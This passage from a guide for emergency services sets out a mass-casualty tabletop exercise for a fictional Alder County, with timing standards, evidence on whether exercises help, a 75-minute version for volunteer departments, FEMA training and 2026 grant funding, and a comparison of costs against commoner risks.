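| 7:00 p.m. | There are 45 patients, 10 of them critical. A bag lies beside the treatment area. A caller reports a second explosion across town. | Should the treatment area move? How many outside ambulances should the county request? Who checks the second report? |
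| 8:10 p.m. | Power fails in Alder and two neighboring counties. The hospital switches to its generator. | Who manages the outage while commanders are still at the warehouse? Who contacts the 30 people on ventilators? |
| Sunday, 3:00 a.m. | The dispatch center had only 216 gallons of fuel when the power failed. The supplier needs 24 hours' notice. | Who can order fuel at this hour, and which site gets it first? |
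| Sunday, 6:00 p.m. | The utility expects the outage to last four days. The state doesn't know whether federal aid is coming. | Who relieves the tired staff? Should the hospital start moving patients? How will the county pay? |

The facilitator should read out the new information and then mostly keep quiet. If a player says "We'd call for more ambulances", useful replies are "Whom would you call?" and "How many do they have on a Saturday night?" The report of a second explosion is false, but the players shouldn't learn that until someone has decided whom to send.

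The county sets these standards in advance, and follows each with a drill or check.

| Standard | Target | Drill or check afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Unified command, with a named place and radio channel | 20 minutes after the explosion | Call the duty supervisors one Saturday without notice |
| Last critical patient leaves | 50 minutes after the explosion | Ask neighboring services what they could send that night |
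| Contact with every known ventilator user | 4 hours after the power fails | Telephone everyone on the list |
| Backup power at dispatch | 12 hours of fuel left when the delivery arrives | Run the generator under load and measure the fuel it burns |
| Relief for the first commanders | 12 hours after the explosion | Check the names on the duty roster |

A tabletop exercise can't measure how long a task takes, so the drills matter. Officials at a tabletop will say they could form a unified command in ten minutes, and they may believe it, but Boston's commanders needed 39 minutes to set up a proper command post. Alder's 20 minutes covers only agreeing on a place and a channel.

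The ambulance target shows how a standard can reveal a decision that has to be made early. Five county ambulances leave after 15 minutes with one critical patient each. A round trip takes an hour, so without outside help the other five patients would wait until minute 75. Outside ambulances take 30 minutes to arrive, so to meet the 50-minute target the county must request at least five by minute 20, probably before anyone has an accurate count of the injured.

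When the power fails, most crews are still busy at the warehouse. Suppose only two teams are free, and each can visit four homes an hour. If they set off at once with the right addresses, they would need 3 hours and 45 minutes to reach all 30 ventilator users, just inside the target.

The fuel problem is harder to foresee. The dispatch generator burns 5 gallons an hour, so 216 gallons last about 43 hours, until roughly 3:20 p.m. on Monday. Keeping a 12-hour reserve requires a delivery by 3:20 a.m. on Monday. If the supplier needs a day's notice, someone has to place the order by 3:20 a.m. on Sunday, 20 minutes after the fourth stage begins. At that hour, most of the people who could approve the order are asleep or still dealing with the explosion. If the players find that only the finance director can sign, they could fix that in a week, and the fix would matter just as much in an ice storm.

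### Do exercises improve performance?

There is encouraging evidence that exercises make responders more confident, but much weaker evidence that they improve results. Skryabina and colleagues (2020) questioned health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in England, which killed 22 people in May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand tended to feel better prepared. That doesn't show that they treated patients faster, and people who attend exercises may be keener to begin with.

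Mass-casualty incidents are too rare and varied to make a fair test of exercises practical. Such a test would assign some counties to hold exercises and others not to, then compare their responses to real disasters. It would be easier to compare routine measures, such as the time taken to form a command post at large fires, before and after training. Until someone does this on a large enough scale, the main evidence for exercises is the specific faults they uncover. For example, a county that learns its generator has half the expected fuel benefits from the exercise, whatever the average effect of exercises may be.

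Exercises can also miss obvious faults. The yearly tabletop exercise before the Boston Marathon did not fix the lack of transport to the runners' shelters, perhaps because nobody asked about it. A facilitator from another county helps because they don't share the local assumptions.

Manchester also shows that emergency services can discover a problem in an exercise and still fail to fix it. In May 2016, a year before the bombing, they held a large exercise called Winchester Accord. According to the public inquiry, the exercise showed that the police officer in initial command could become overwhelmed and fail to keep the other services informed. The police did not correct this, and it happened again on the night of the attack. The fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena.

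Such failures are common enough that Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy called their 2006 study of disaster reports *Lessons We Don't Learn*. They found the same problems with communication, leadership and planning in report after report. The reasons are mostly mundane. The officer responsible for a correction moves to another job, or nobody requests the money for it. Some corrections, like "enhance coordination", are too vague for anyone to tell when they are complete.

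FEMA advises making corrective actions as specific and measurable as objectives, and keeping senior leaders informed of progress. A usable entry for Alder County would be "By March 1, the dispatch manager signs a contract for fuel delivery within 12 hours, and the emergency manager tests it with a call at night." The county should keep to about five entries, because a plan with 40 will probably produce fewer repairs. It can start its next exercise by reading out the unfinished items from the last one in front of the people who promised to finish them.

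### A shorter version for a volunteer department

Most American firefighters are volunteers, and few of their departments can spare 124 staff hours. But a volunteer chief can run a useful tabletop exercise in 75 minutes on an ordinary training night, with only the department's officers, a dispatcher, someone from the ambulance service and an officer from a neighboring department.

- **Introduction (10 minutes).** The chief explains the rules and gives everyone a map.
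- **Explosion (20 minutes).** It is 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, and there has been an explosion at a church hall during a large funeral. Each officer writes down who could really come.
- **Patients (20 minutes).** There are 25 injured people, and the nearest outside ambulance is 35 minutes away. The group decides who takes command, where to put the patients and whom to call.
- **Power failure (15 minutes).** The lights go out across the district. The group works out how long the station, the radios and the dispatch center will keep running.
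- **One repair (10 minutes).** The group picks the worst problem, one person to fix it and a date.

The weekday afternoon matters because many volunteers work in another town. A department with 25 names on its roster may find that only six could respond. It should then plan to call neighboring departments immediately, rather than waiting for its own crew to report back. The written record can fit on one page.

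### Free training

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021) teaches the method to planners, facilitators, evaluators and senior leaders. One trained person per county is probably enough, since that person can help the smaller departments. FEMA also offers a free online introduction to exercises, and its Center for Domestic Preparedness in Alabama trains local responders at federal expense.

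Courses that require travel are less dependable than online ones. FEMA canceled classes at the National Fire Academy in March 2025 and resumed them later that year. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a county may not be able to get one of its advisers to run an exercise. A county can use the downloadable packages without an adviser, and it can save copies now.

### Federal grants in 2026

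FEMA made more than $1.5 billion available through seven preparedness programs in fiscal year 2026, according to WaterISAC's *FEMA Announces $1.5 Billion to Help Critical Infrastructure Entities and Local Communities*. Most of it is in one program, which FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) puts at $1.064 billion. Of that, $394.25 million is for states and $584.25 million is for urban areas at high risk of terrorism. The rest of the program's money is for border security and cannot pay for exercises.

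A fire department can't apply for this money itself. Each state's administrative agency applies and then makes awards to local governments. The program requires no local contribution and allows spending on exercises that help prepare for terrorism, even if they are also useful in other disasters. Alder's tabletop would qualify more easily if its scenario keeps the explosion than if it covers only a power failure. The grant does not cover wear on fire trucks and ambulances or the upkeep of medical supplies, which makes a full-scale exercise harder to fund.

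States must spend at least 30% of the state and urban-area funds on five national priorities, including at least 3% on election security and 10% on border and immigration enforcement. They must also spend at least 35% on preventing terrorism through law enforcement. The same project can count toward both requirements, so between 35% and 65% is left for everything else. Protecting crowded places is one of the five priorities, and FEMA wants people who respond to incidents there to train in the standard command system. A chief could therefore present an exercise like Alder's as part of that priority.

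FEMA also planned to withhold 20% of each state's award, or about $213 million nationally, until the state met conditions on elections, such as checking the citizenship of registered voters. A federal judge blocked this on September 28, according to *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB. The judge held that Congress had not authorized the conditions and that they were not related closely enough to the grants' purpose. The plaintiffs were cities and counties in Ohio, Tennessee and Texas, so a chief elsewhere may want to ask the state agency whether the state can draw its full award.

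The Emergency Management Performance Grant suits most counties better because it covers all hazards and requires no link to terrorism. Govly's *FEMA FY26 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program for State and Local Agencies* (2026) lists $337.25 million in total funding, with awards from about $871,000 to $25.6 million. Either the state's administrative agency or its emergency management agency can apply, according to HigherGov's *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026). The program has traditionally required matching funds, and local staff time can often meet that requirement.

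The larger figure in FireRescue1's *FEMA announces $420M in grants for emergency management* (2026) appears to combine this grant with the $83 million that FEMA (2026) offered for building and equipping emergency operations centers. The first grant is the better fit for a county that wants only a tabletop exercise.

Fire departments can also win money directly. Carey (2026), in *FEMA awards $648M to over 1,600 fire departments, first responder organizations*, reported a round of awards on October 1 that works out to an average of about $400,000. A few large awards may raise that average well above what a small department would get.

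The 2026 application periods for the homeland security and emergency management grants closed in July. But the homeland security money can be spent until August 31, 2029, so a chief can still ask how the state plans to use its share. A one-page proposal with objectives and a budget would also be ready for the 2027 round.

### How dependable the money is

FEMA's difficulties in 2026 have more to do with delivering money than with the size of its budget. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 spending bill, lists $5.7 billion for the agency, an increase of more than $873 million. But in July, 25 states sued, accusing the administration of withholding hundreds of millions of dollars in preparedness and security grants to force changes in election and immigration policy, according to CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration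 of withholding funding* (2026).

The disruption began after the president ordered a review of federal grants in early 2025. The Department of Homeland Security ended some grants and paused others, and GAO's *DHS Grants* found in September 2026 that this had disrupted some of the work they paid for. Grawert and Abazajian (2026), writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute critical of the cuts, argue in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities* that the cancellations and staff reductions exceeded the president's authority and weakened FEMA's response to disasters. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, describes FEMA as rebuilding, while states remain unsure what help to expect after a disaster.

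Counties should therefore pay for the basic exercise themselves and use grants for extras, because a $6,200 tabletop that depends on a federal payment may never happen. FEMA urges applicants to start planning to maintain their existing capabilities with other funding. The exercise should also include this uncertainty, so Alder's last stage leaves the players without a promise of federal aid.

### The cost against commoner risks

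A chief has to justify spending even $6,200 against everything else the department does. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a county assigns harm points to three kinds of event.

| Event | Expected number in ten years | Harm per event | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crash with ten badly injured people | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Power failure lasting several days | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bombing in a crowd | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

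The bombing accounts for about 1.4% of the expected harm. If AI doubled its likelihood, the share would rise to about 2.8%. At either share, a small county has little reason to buy equipment useful only after a bombing. A city with several convention centers would have a higher share, so its planners should use their own estimates.

Bombings may deserve more than 1.4% of training time, because crews get better at handling car crashes by working them every week, while a bombing requires decisions that most commanders have never made. Alder's tabletop avoids much of the conflict between training for bombings and training for other emergencies. Four of its five standards would also apply to a serious crash or an ice storm, and the fifth, relief for tired commanders, applies to any long incident.

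The $6,200 may still be better spent on something else. At $20 each, it would buy 310 smoke alarms, and fires kill more than 3,000 American civilians in a typical year. A district where many homes lack a working alarm should probably install alarms first and run the 75-minute tabletop exercise, which costs almost nothing. Spending on firefighters' health may also be better, since heart attacks and other sudden cardiac events have long been a leading cause of death on duty.

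For a small department with little time or money, a reasonable order would be:

1. Confirm the night and weekend phone numbers for the police, hospital, utility and neighboring departments.
2. Measure how long the station and dispatch center can run on the fuel they actually have.
3. Replace old bomb evacuation cards with the current ones.
4. Hold the 75-minute tabletop and finish the one repair it produces.
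5. Practice the weakest task with a neighboring department.
6. Apply for a grant to buy whatever the exercises showed was missing.

Buying comes last because the department can only guess at what it lacks until the earlier steps are done. It may need a fuel contract more than another trailer of medical supplies.
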